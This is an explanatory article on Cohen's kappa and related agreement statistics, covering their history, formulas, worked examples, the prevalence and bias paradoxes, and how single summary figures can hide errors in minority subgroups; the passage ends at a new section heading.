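# Cohen's kappa, overall accuracy and the errors they hide in minority subgroups

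## Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa, 1960 to 1977

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels for the same cases agree beyond what their overall label frequencies would produce by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen published the statistic in 1960 for pairs of human raters, such as two psychiatrists who diagnose the same patients. Researchers now also use it to check machine classifiers, automated essay scorers, AI models that grade other models' answers, and models that simulate survey respondents, usually by comparing the model's labels with labels from people or records.

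Analysts calculate both kappa and accuracy, the share of cases that a model labels correctly, from a single table of counts that does not record who the cases were. A model can therefore score well on either measure while it labels the members of a small group no better than chance, or while its predictions leave out that group's opinions. This follows from the formulas, most of which statisticians and psychologists worked out between 1955 and 1977.

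### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease, and biopsies later show who had it. The biopsy results are the reference labels, which are treated as correct. Cross-tabulating them with the model's predictions gives four counts.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts ill | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Model predicts healthy | 20 | 910 | 930 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

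Four quantities follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly, here (30 + 910) / 1,000 = 0.94.
- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the label of interest, here 50 / 1,000 = 0.05.
- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model finds, here 30 / 50 = 0.60.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model clears, here 910 / 950, or about 0.96.

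Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 0.05, sensitivity has one twentieth of the weight in overall accuracy. A model that classifies everyone as healthy misses all 50 ill people, but its accuracy is 0.95, slightly higher than that of the model in the table.

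Often neither set of labels can be assumed correct, as when two doctors read the same scans. Statisticians then call the share of matching labels observed agreement instead of accuracy. It is calculated the same way, and it can also hide frequent disagreement in minority subgroups.

### Raw agreement and Scott's pi

Before kappa, many researchers reported only observed agreement, a practice that Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, call primitive. Others ran a chi-square test on the table of ratings. That test detects any association between two raters, including consistent disagreement, so a large chi-square value may not mean that they agree.

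Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree when they mostly use one label. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, illustrates this with four invented observers who each answer "yes" or "no" on 100 subjects. Observers A and B each say "yes" 20 times, ten of them on the same subjects, so they agree on 80 of the 100. Observer C says "no" to everything and also agrees with A on 80. Observer D says "yes" 20 times, but on subjects unrelated to A's choices, and still agrees with A on 68. By raw agreement, C matches A as well as B does, even though C's answers don't depend on the subjects.

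When the split is more lopsided, chance alone can produce a level of agreement that most readers would take for success. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, repeat an example in which 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who assign labels at random in those proportions will both choose "statement" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of utterances and "request" for another 0.25%. Their chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, so two coders who agree on 90% have done worse than chance.

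The psychologist William Scott had made a related complaint in 1955, writing that percentage agreement is "biased in favor of dimensions with a small number of categories". He worked on content analysis, in which coders sort passages of text or interview answers into categories. Coders who pick at random agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement therefore makes a scheme with fewer categories look more reliable.

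In 1954 Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein had already proposed a correction, a coefficient now called S, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. Scott saw that a researcher could inflate S by adding categories that nobody would use. If two coders agree on 70% of items in a two-category scheme, chance agreement under S is 0.50 and the coefficient is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Adding two unused categories lowers chance agreement to 0.25 and raises the coefficient to 0.60, even though the coders' labels are unchanged.

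Scott's own coefficient, pi, calculates chance agreement from the labels the coders actually gave. It pools both coders' labels to find each category's share, then squares the shares and adds them up. The sum is the agreement expected from two coders who label independently, each following the pooled distribution. Unused categories add nothing to the sum and a very common category adds a great deal, so pi also solves the problem in the dialogue example.

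### Cohen's formula

Cohen kept Scott's general plan but changed the baseline. In Scott's version, both raters share one set of label frequencies, while Cohen let each rater keep their own.

A standard example has two readers, A and B, who each say "yes" or "no" to the same 50 grant proposals.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A says no | 10 | 15 | 25 |
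| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The readers agree on 20 + 15 = 35 of the 50 proposals, so observed agreement is 35 / 50 = 0.70. Chance agreement depends on the marginal totals. Reader A says "yes" to 50% of the proposals and reader B to 60%. If their choices were independent, both would say "yes" to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the proposals and "no" to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

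The readers have thus beaten chance by 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The most by which anybody could have beaten it is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

The readers therefore achieved 40% of the agreement available beyond chance. The baseline is calculated from the margins and does not describe how either reader reached a decision, so the figure does not mean that they judged 40% of the proposals properly and guessed the rest.

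Scott's pi is slightly lower than kappa on these data. The readers' average rate of "yes" is 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and pi is about 0.394. Artstein and Poesio note that pi can never exceed kappa, and that the two are equal only when both raters use each label at the same rate. The gap is usually small, but it can matter when a result is judged against a fixed threshold. They cite work by Di Eugenio and Glass in which the result fell above or below 0.67, a threshold then common in computational linguistics, depending on the choice of baseline.

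If one rater says "yes" much more often than the other, Cohen's chance agreement falls below Scott's, so the raters score slightly higher on kappa than on Scott's pi. A model that overuses a label benefits in the same way. The psychologist Rebecca Zwick later advised researchers to compare the raters' label frequencies before computing any coefficient, because a large difference between them may be the most important finding in the table.

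Kappa reveals differences between the pairs of Bland's observers that raw agreement obscured. It is 0.37 for A and B, but exactly 0 when A is paired with either the observer who always says "no" or the observer whose answers are unrelated to A's. In the screening example, the model that finds 30 of the 50 ill people has a chance agreement of 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.887 and a kappa of 0.47. The model that calls everybody healthy has a kappa of 0, although its accuracy is higher.

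Kappa is lower than observed agreement unless agreement is perfect. A negative kappa means that two raters agree less often than expected by chance. The lowest possible value is −1, which two raters reach when each says "yes" to half of the cases and they never agree. Bland mistakenly writes that kappa can take any negative value. Kappa also changes with prevalence even when the raters' skill stays the same, a property that set off a long dispute from the late 1980s.

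A kappa from a small sample is also imprecise. The first published formulas for its standard error were wrong, mostly giving values that were too large, and Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt replaced them in 1969 in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*. Bland gives a simpler approximation, the square root of p(1 − p) / (n(1 − c)²), where p is observed agreement, c is chance agreement and n is the number of cases. For the 50 grant proposals this gives 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.40 runs from about 0.15 to 0.65.

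### Weighted kappa and its quadratic form

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of psychiatrists choosing between personality disorder, neurosis and psychosis. A clinician would probably worry more about a split between neurosis and psychosis than one between neurosis and personality disorder. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let researchers assign a penalty to each kind of disagreement. They should set these penalties before they collect the data.

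The extension is simplest to follow if kappa is first turned around, so that it counts disagreements:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

In the grant example this is 1 − 0.30 / 0.50, again 0.40. Weighted kappa replaces the observed and expected disagreement with weighted totals. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) sets out the usual procedure, which starts with two tables. The first records how often each pair of labels occurs, and the second uses the margins to calculate how often each pair would occur if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Every count in both tables is multiplied by the penalty for that pair, and each table is added up. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the first total divided by the second.

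For ordered labels such as essay grades, the most common penalties grow with the distance between the two labels. Linear weights are 1 for a disagreement of one step, 2 for two steps and 3 for three. Quadratic weights are the squares of these distances, 1, 4 and 9, and kappa computed with them is called quadratic weighted kappa.

Squared distances make it possible to write the statistic without any table. The observed penalty per case is then the average squared difference between the two scores, in other words the mean squared error. The chance penalty is the average squared difference between a score drawn at random from one rater and a score drawn separately from the other. For two unrelated draws, that average equals the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference of the two means. Hence:

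quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − mean squared error / (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

The variances here divide by the number of cases, not by one less.

In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) reanalysed diagnoses of multiple sclerosis that show how much the choice of penalty matters. Two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, had each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or absent. They put only 64 patients in the same class. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 patients as certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist classed 44 as certain.

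Plain kappa for the 149 pairs of diagnoses in this table is 0.21. With the classes numbered from 1 to 4, the mean squared error is 1.13, the variances are 1.09 and 1.03, and the means differ by 0.51, which adds 0.26 when squared. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.13 / 2.37, or 0.52. Linear weights give 0.38.

The quadratic formula mainly rewards avoiding large errors. One error of three steps counts as much as nine errors of one step, so a scorer that is often slightly wrong can get a higher weighted kappa than one that is usually right but occasionally far off.

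Quadratically weighted kappa also measures error relative to the spread of the scores, so the same amount of error can produce different values. Suppose a machine and a teacher grade two batches of essays with equal average marks, and the mean squared error is 0.5 in both batches. In the first batch, each grader's marks have a variance of 1, so kappa is 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the second, the essays are more alike and each variance is 0.4, so kappa is 1 − 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.38. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide from 2025, explains that reliability depends on how varied the population is, because a given amount of error matters more when patients are similar.

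Systematic shifts between two raters' marks lower quadratic weighted kappa but not the ordinary Pearson correlation. A machine that marks every essay exactly one point higher than the teacher has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the teacher. If the teacher's marks have a variance of 1, its quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Quadratic weighted kappa has the same algebraic form as the concordance correlation coefficient, a 1989 measure for continuous data. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) explains that this coefficient penalises differences in scale and average level that the Pearson correlation ignores.

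Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a compressed scale only mildly, though. If essays are spread evenly over the marks 1 to 5, and a machine gives a 2 to every essay that deserves a 1, a 4 to every essay that deserves a 5, and the right mark to all the others, it misgrades two essays in five. The mean squared error is 0.4, the variances of the deserved marks and the machine's marks are 2 and 0.8, and the means are equal, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 2.8 = 0.86. Plain kappa is 0.50. Someone who saw only the 0.86 would have no reason to suspect that the machine never gives a 1 or a 5. A machine that gave every essay a 3 would score 0 on either version.

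Researchers have not agreed on which weights are right. The psychometrician Warrens reports that they generally regard the choice as arbitrary, even when they follow an established scheme. The main argument for quadratic weights comes from Fleiss and Cohen, who showed in 1973 that kappa with these weights can be read as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical data. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, a 2024 work on ordered ratings, finds no guidelines on the choice and considers linear weights easier to interpret. It advises researchers to report an unscaled figure alongside kappa, such as the average size of the disagreements, because kappa expresses disagreement only relative to chance. This seems sensible given the two batches of essays above. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers*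 (2019) adds that any weighted kappa loses information by condensing the table into one number.

### The Landis and Koch bands

A kappa of 0.40 can't be judged good or bad without a standard, and the most popular standard comes from the multiple sclerosis paper. Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for the strength of agreement in their example, so they labelled ranges of kappa.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
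|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch based their 1977 cut-offs for kappa on their own opinion, not on data or theory. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example in their paper.

Later users dropped the caveat. By 1999, according to Banerjee and colleagues, the bands had become standards in the literature. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, a March 2026 study that compared physiotherapists' ratings with patients' own, called the same cut-offs "established guidelines" and treated a kappa of 0.41 or more as potentially meaningful in the clinic. Rival schemes are no better founded. Fleiss put excellent agreement above 0.75 and poor agreement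 below 0.40. The statistician Douglas Altman merged and renamed some of the Landis and Koch bands, and Bland prefers Altman's version partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true.

Any such scheme can mislead, because kappa depends on much besides the quality of the labels. If two raters each label 85% of cases correctly and make their errors independently and evenly across the wrong answers, their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two equally common categories and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten. Changing the weights can also change the band. The Winnipeg diagnoses are "fair" under plain kappa and "moderate" under quadratic weights. The confidence interval for the 50 grant proposals stretches from "slight" to "substantial". A band name means very little without the number of categories, the weights and the sample size.

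### Minority categories and minority subgroups

Much confusion about kappa comes from the two meanings of "minority". A minority category is a rare label, such as a rare disease or an unpopular survey answer. A minority subgroup is a small group of people or cases defined by something other than the label, such as age, language or ethnicity. In the screening example, the 50 ill people make up a minority category. Patients over 85 would be a minority subgroup, which would include both healthy and ill people.

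"Under-representation" is similarly ambiguous. A group can be under-represented in the data, meaning that it supplies few of the cases developers use to train or test a model, or in the output, meaning that the model predicts the group's answers or outcomes less often than they actually occur.

Thin data on a group and predictions that leave out its minority opinion can each occur without the other. Suppose a survey includes 100 members of a religious minority, of whom 60 support a policy and 40 oppose it, and a model predicts the group's most common answer for every member. The model predicts 100 supporters and no opponents. If the survey had reached 1,000 members with the same split, the group would be amply represented in the data, but the model would still miss all 400 opponents. Another survey might reach only ten members, four of them opponents, and a model might predict exactly four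 opponents. Its predictions would match the split in the data, although ten people are too few to show that the model would do as well on the next ten.

Scott and Cohen designed their corrections to account for unequal label frequencies, which is the problem that minority categories pose. A model that never predicts the rarer of two labels has a kappa of 0, but with more labels a model can ignore the rare ones and still score well above 0. The essay-scoring machine that never gave a 1 or a 5 had an unweighted kappa of 0.50.

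Kappa makes no correction for minority subgroups, because its formula uses only the counts of cases with each pair of labels. The screening model makes 60 errors, missing 20 ill people and raising 40 false alarms. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 people belong to one small community. Accuracy would be 0.94 and kappa 0.47 whether all the errors fell outside that community or every one of its members was misdiagnosed. Weighted kappa has the same limitation, because its penalties depend only on the two labels.

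Kappa can account for a group only if an analyst computes it on that group's cases alone, which gives a within-group kappa. Landis and Koch did this in 1977. The two neurologists had also reviewed 69 patients from New Orleans, and Landis and Koch reported separate kappas of 0.208 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.297 for the New Orleans patients. A formal test found no significant difference between them. However, because there were so few New Orleans patients, the standard error of their kappa was about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for Winnipeg, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size.

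## How rare labels distort kappa, 1988 to 2026

Landis and Koch compared kappas between the Winnipeg and New Orleans patients. Such comparisons are difficult when samples are small, and also because kappa depends on how common each label is. If nearly everyone in one group has the same label, that group's kappa can be far lower than another's, even though the raters or the model make mistakes equally often in both.

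Thompson and Walter described this dependence in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), written for epidemiologists who used kappa to judge yes-or-no measurements. Two years later, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published two articles titled *High agreement but low kappa*, whose examples became known as the kappa paradoxes.

### The two kappa paradoxes

The prevalence paradox is that raters who agree on most cases can still have a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. In both rows of this table, raters A and B each label 100 cases "yes" or "no" and agree on 85.

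| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mostly yes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

With an even split, the raters would agree on half the cases by chance, and they achieve 0.35 of the remaining 0.50. When they mostly say "yes", chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and they achieve only 0.07 of the remaining 0.22.

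*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a more extreme case. Both raters say "yes" to the same 90 cases, and each says "no" to five cases where the other says "yes". They agree on 90% of the cases, but their kappa is −0.05.

In the bias paradox, two raters who use the labels at different rates can have a higher kappa than two raters who use them at similar rates, even though both pairs agree equally often. Shankar and Bangdiwala give these examples, in which each pair agrees on 60 cases out of 100.

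| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rates of "yes" (60 and 70) | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Different rates of "yes" (60 and 30) | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In the pair where A says "yes" twice as often as B, this difference lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa. Most people would still worry more about this pair than the other.

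### The prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two indices that separate these effects:

- prevalence index = (both yes − both no) / number of cases
- bias index = (only A yes − only B yes) / number of cases

The prevalence index is 0 when the raters agree on as many "yes" cases as "no" cases, and approaches 1 or −1 when nearly all their agreement is on one label. The bias index is 0 when both raters say "yes" equally often. With two labels, chance agreement equals half of (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²). Substituting this into the formula for kappa gives:

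kappa = 1 − 2 × share of disagreements / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

Both paradoxes follow from the divisor. If the share of disagreements stays the same, a larger prevalence index shrinks the divisor and lowers kappa, while a larger bias index increases the divisor and raises kappa. For the raters who mostly said "yes", the indices are 0.75 and 0.05, so kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.32.

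Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe a case from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners checked dogs for an eye abnormality and decided, eye by eye, whether each dog was fit to breed. They disagreed on seven of 60 left eyes and one of 58 right eyes. Kappa was 0.18 for the left eyes and 0.91 for the right.

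Kowalska and colleagues then altered the left-eye data so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements. Kappa rose to 0.77. Each disagreement had lowered kappa by an average of about 0.12 in the real data, but by 0.03 in the balanced data. When one label is rare, a few disagreements can therefore move kappa from one end of the Landis and Koch scale to the other.

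The examiners also differed in strictness, which limited the left-eye result. One failed two left eyes and the other failed seven, so they could not have agreed on every eye. Given those totals, the highest possible kappa was 0.41. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting this maximum and the two indices alongside kappa to help readers interpret it.

### Groups with equal error rates and unequal kappas

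The prevalence paradox is especially likely to mislead analysts when they compare groups. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 in both. Half of one group is ill, but only 5% of the other.

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, predicted ill | 450 | 45 |
| Ill, predicted healthy | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, predicted ill | 50 | 95 |
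| Healthy, predicted healthy | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The model misdiagnoses 100 people in each group and is equally likely to detect an ill person in either. An analyst who saw only the kappas might conclude that the model worked much worse for the group with less illness. At a prevalence of 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be 0.14.

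Equal kappas can also hide different error rates. If sensitivity and specificity in the 50% group dropped to about 0.72, kappa would be about 0.43 in both groups, but the model would misdiagnose 28% of that group and 10% of the other.

In *AnemiaScore* (Macciò, Sanna and colleagues, August 2026), one subgroup had a kappa of exactly 0 despite high agreement. The study tested rules that use five blood measurements to suggest intravenous iron, an oral protein called lactoferrin, or watchful waiting for cancer patients with anaemia. It compared these suggestions with decisions that oncologists at an Italian hospital had already made for 180 patients. Agreement was 77.8% and kappa 0.64 across all patients, but results varied widely between subgroups.

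| Subgroup | Patients | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute iron deficiency | 72 | 84.7% | 0.00 |
| Functional iron deficiency | 55 | 85.5% | 0.73 |
| No iron deficiency detected by the rules | 53 | 60.4% | 0.22 |

The rules assigned intravenous iron to all 72 patients with absolute iron deficiency, meaning very low iron stores. The oncologists had chosen it for 61 of them. When one side always gives the same label, chance agreement (here 1 × 0.847) equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The rules gave varied suggestions for patients with functional iron deficiency, whose bodies have iron but cannot use it properly. In that group, almost the same level of agreement produced a kappa of 0.73.

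Macciò and colleagues also grouped the patients by severity. The oncologists and the rules both assigned intravenous iron to all 15 patients with severe anaemia, the only subgroup with perfect agreement. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which left kappa undefined because its formula would divide by zero. A report that listed only kappas would not show this agreement.

Macciò and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0 to a limitation of the statistic, which is fair as far as agreement is concerned. But the figure also reflects that, within that subgroup, the rules could not pick out the 11 patients whom the oncologists had treated differently. The study can't show whether those patients needed different treatment, because it compared the rules with local practice rather than an independent standard.

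### Measuring agreement on each label separately

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution in 1990 was to replace the single coefficient with two figures, one for each label:

- positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)
- negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + disagreements)

Positive and negative agreement are 0.84 and 0.86 for the evenly split raters above. They are 0.91 and 0.40 for the raters who mostly said "yes", so those raters agreed much less on "no". The dog examiners' figures for left eyes were 0.94 for passes and 0.22 for failures. Positive agreement is better known in machine learning as the F1 score.

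De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues argued in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (2013) for reporting agreement separately for positive and negative findings. A doctor usually wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis, and that likelihood may differ greatly between a positive and a negative finding. Separate figures give it directly, whereas kappa combines both findings and rescales the result.

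With three or more labels, an analyst can compute a kappa for each one by merging all the others into a single category. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, write it for a category c as:

kappa for c = (observed agreement on c − chance agreement on c) / (1 − chance agreement on c)

The kappa for a single category c counts two raters as agreeing on a case if both choose c or if neither does. Warrens showed that the overall kappa is a weighted average of these category kappas. Each weight is 1 minus the category's chance agreement. Chance agreement is high for a rare label, so the label has little influence on the overall kappa.

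The essay-scoring machine from the previous section never gave a 1 or a 5, yet its overall kappa was 0.50. Its category kappas were 0 for the marks 1 and 5, 0.55 for 2 and 4, and 1 for 3. The zeros make it clear that the machine failed on the extreme marks. With only two labels, though, category kappas add nothing, because both equal the overall kappa.

### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Other researchers kept a single coefficient but changed the correction for chance. Byrt and colleagues suggested calculating what kappa would be if both of their indices were 0. They called the result the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

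PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Both tables with 85% agreement have a PABAK of 0.70. For two labels, PABAK is identical to the 1954 coefficient S, and it removes the prevalence paradox by ignoring label frequencies. In the previous section's screening example, PABAK is 0.88 for the model that found 30 of the 50 ill people and 0.90 for the model that classified everyone as healthy. Kappa was 0.47 for the useful model and 0 for the useless one, so PABAK discards the information that Scott and Cohen had tried to include.

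The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, in which chance agreement falls as the labels become more skewed. It has the same overall form as kappa. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out, its chance agreement is:

chance agreement in AC1 = sum over all labels of share × (1 − share) / (number of labels − 1)

Each label's share is its average frequency across the raters. With two labels, the expression becomes 2 × share × (1 − share), which never exceeds 0.5. Gwet argued that chance agreement should not exceed this limit, and that the paradoxes arise because Cohen's version can approach 1. For the raters who mostly said "yes", chance agreement under AC1 is 0.22 instead of 0.78, which gives a coefficient of 0.81.

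Using AC1 instead of kappa can change how agreement in real data is classified. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied both to diagnoses of personality disorders made by pairs of clinicians. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair's ratings gave a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial".

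Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, objected that the two coefficients measure different things. When two sets of labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. Of the two screening models, the one that finds nobody has a higher AC1 (0.95) than the useful one (0.93). A 2025 review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns against comparing AC1 values with kappas or applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

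Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised in 1988, because it stays closer to observed agreement when labels are skewed. It squares the number of cases on which the raters agree for each label, adds the squares, and divides by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. For the two raters who never agreed on a "no", B is 0.895 and AC1 is 0.89. These high values are more troubling than kappa's −0.05 for anyone who cares about the "no" cases, because they hide the raters' failure to agree on any of them.

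### Quantity, allocation and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Geographers met the same problem when they compared satellite maps of land cover with conditions on the ground. Pontius and Millones argued in 2011 that they should abandon kappa and divide the total disagreement into two parts:

- quantity disagreement = half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between each label's share in the two sets
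- allocation disagreement = total disagreement − quantity disagreement

A map has quantity disagreement if, for example, it shows too much forest overall, and allocation disagreement if the total is right but some of the forest is in the wrong place. The useful screening model predicts illness for 70 people when 50 are ill, so its quantity disagreement is 0.02, and its remaining disagreement, 0.04, is allocation. The model that classifies everybody as healthy has a disagreement of 0.05, all of it quantity, because every error is a missed case.

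The main rival to kappa for scoring classifiers is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the biochemist Brian Matthews introduced in 1975. For two labels it is simply the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the reference labels, each coded as 0 or 1:

Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa*, Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) explain that kappa is the harmonic mean of two quantities and the Matthews coefficient is the geometric mean of the same two. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient are equal when there are as many false alarms as missed cases.

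The choice between kappa and the Matthews coefficient makes little difference for models that do better than chance. Chicco and colleagues compared the two on a thousand tables and found that, when both were positive, they never differed by more than 0.11. Large gaps appeared only below 0. If a model gets every case wrong, its Matthews coefficient is −1, but its kappa can be anywhere between −1 and 0.

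Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, consider those negative values a reason to stop scoring classifiers with kappa. They argue that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa. In one of their examples, a model gets one positive and one negative case right, raises one false alarm, and misses a growing number of positive cases. As the missed cases increase from one to about four, kappa falls from 0 to −0.21. It then rises to −0.02 at 100 missed cases, while the Matthews coefficient keeps falling, to −0.49.

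This behaviour is odd, but its practical importance is doubtful. The reversals in Delgado and Tibau's tables all involve negative kappas, and few people would choose between two models that were both worse than chance. In the two-label examples, each additional missed case also adds a positive case, so the classifiers are not tested on the same data. On a fixed set of yes-or-no cases, a model that finds more positives without raising more false alarms always gets a higher kappa. Their objection is therefore weaker when developers test rival models on the same data, as they usually do.

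None of these alternatives solves the problem of comparing groups. The next table shows their results for the two groups in which the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90.

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.80 | 0.50 |
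| Quantity disagreement | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Allocation disagreement | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model's Matthews coefficient is lower in the group with less illness, but its AC1 is higher. Its PABAK is the same in both groups only because its sensitivity equals its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, PABAK would be 0.65 at 50% prevalence and 0.88 at 5%.

An analyst who has trustworthy reference labels can avoid the problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each group. This is not possible when two raters have equal standing, because neither set of labels counts as correct. Delgado and Tibau mention researchers who would then select samples with similar label frequencies, but this is practical only if each group has enough cases with the rarer label.

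### The defence of kappa

In the 2005 article *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*, the biostatistician Werner Vach rejected the idea that the paradoxes reveal a fault. Vach argued that agreement is harder to demonstrate when the cases barely vary, so a measure of agreement beyond chance should be lower for such cases.

If two radiologists read 100 scans, 99 of them clear, and both call every scan clear, they agree completely. But their agreement doesn't show whether either can recognise a tumour. Only the abnormal scan tested that, and both missed it. Agreement on the clear scans comes easily, so it is weak evidence of skill. On this view, kappa is low because the data contain little evidence that the raters can tell cases apart, and a high coefficient would overstate the skill they had shown.

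The examples that critics use against kappa often fit this reading. The raters who agreed on 90% of cases with a kappa of −0.05 never both said "no" to the same case. The two dog examiners both failed only one of the eight left eyes that either of them failed, but six of the seven right eyes. A breeder wondering whether a second examiner would confirm a failure would learn more from the kappas of 0.18 and 0.91 than from the agreement rates of 88% and 98%. Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews coefficient, but they also welcome low values in tables with high accuracy, because the classifiers concerned are far from perfect.

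Although the two groups have equal error rates, the difference in kappa reflects a real difference in how often a positive prediction is right. In the group with 50% prevalence, 450 of the 500 people whom the model predicts to be ill are ill (90%). In the group with 5% prevalence, only 45 of 140 are (32%).

Random mistakes in recording who has a disease usually make the disease's link with a cause, such as smoking, look weaker than it is. Thompson and Walter concluded in 1988 that, under certain circumstances, kappa can indicate how much these mistakes distort the odds ratio, a common measure of that link.

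Much of the dispute stems from the difference between agreement and reliability, as de Vet and colleagues define them. Agreement is an absolute measure of how often two raters give the same answer. Reliability is relative to a particular population, since it measures how well the ratings distinguish that population's members. Kappa measures reliability, so it has to change with the population. De Vet and colleagues think clinicians mostly need agreement, and Vach's defence of kappa is strongest for people who need reliability.

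However, the defence does not make kappas comparable between groups. If a population's variety legitimately affects kappa, a gap between two groups may come from the populations, the raters or both. A low kappa within a group is good evidence that the labels distinguish poorly between its members. It can't show that a model makes more mistakes there than elsewhere, which is what people usually suspect when they compare a minority subgroup with everyone else.

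The alternatives to kappa change how much weight a missed diagnosis gets relative to a false alarm, or a rare label relative to a common one. Like kappa, they use only the table of counts, so they don't show which people the errors affect.

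## What happens to kappa when groups are pooled

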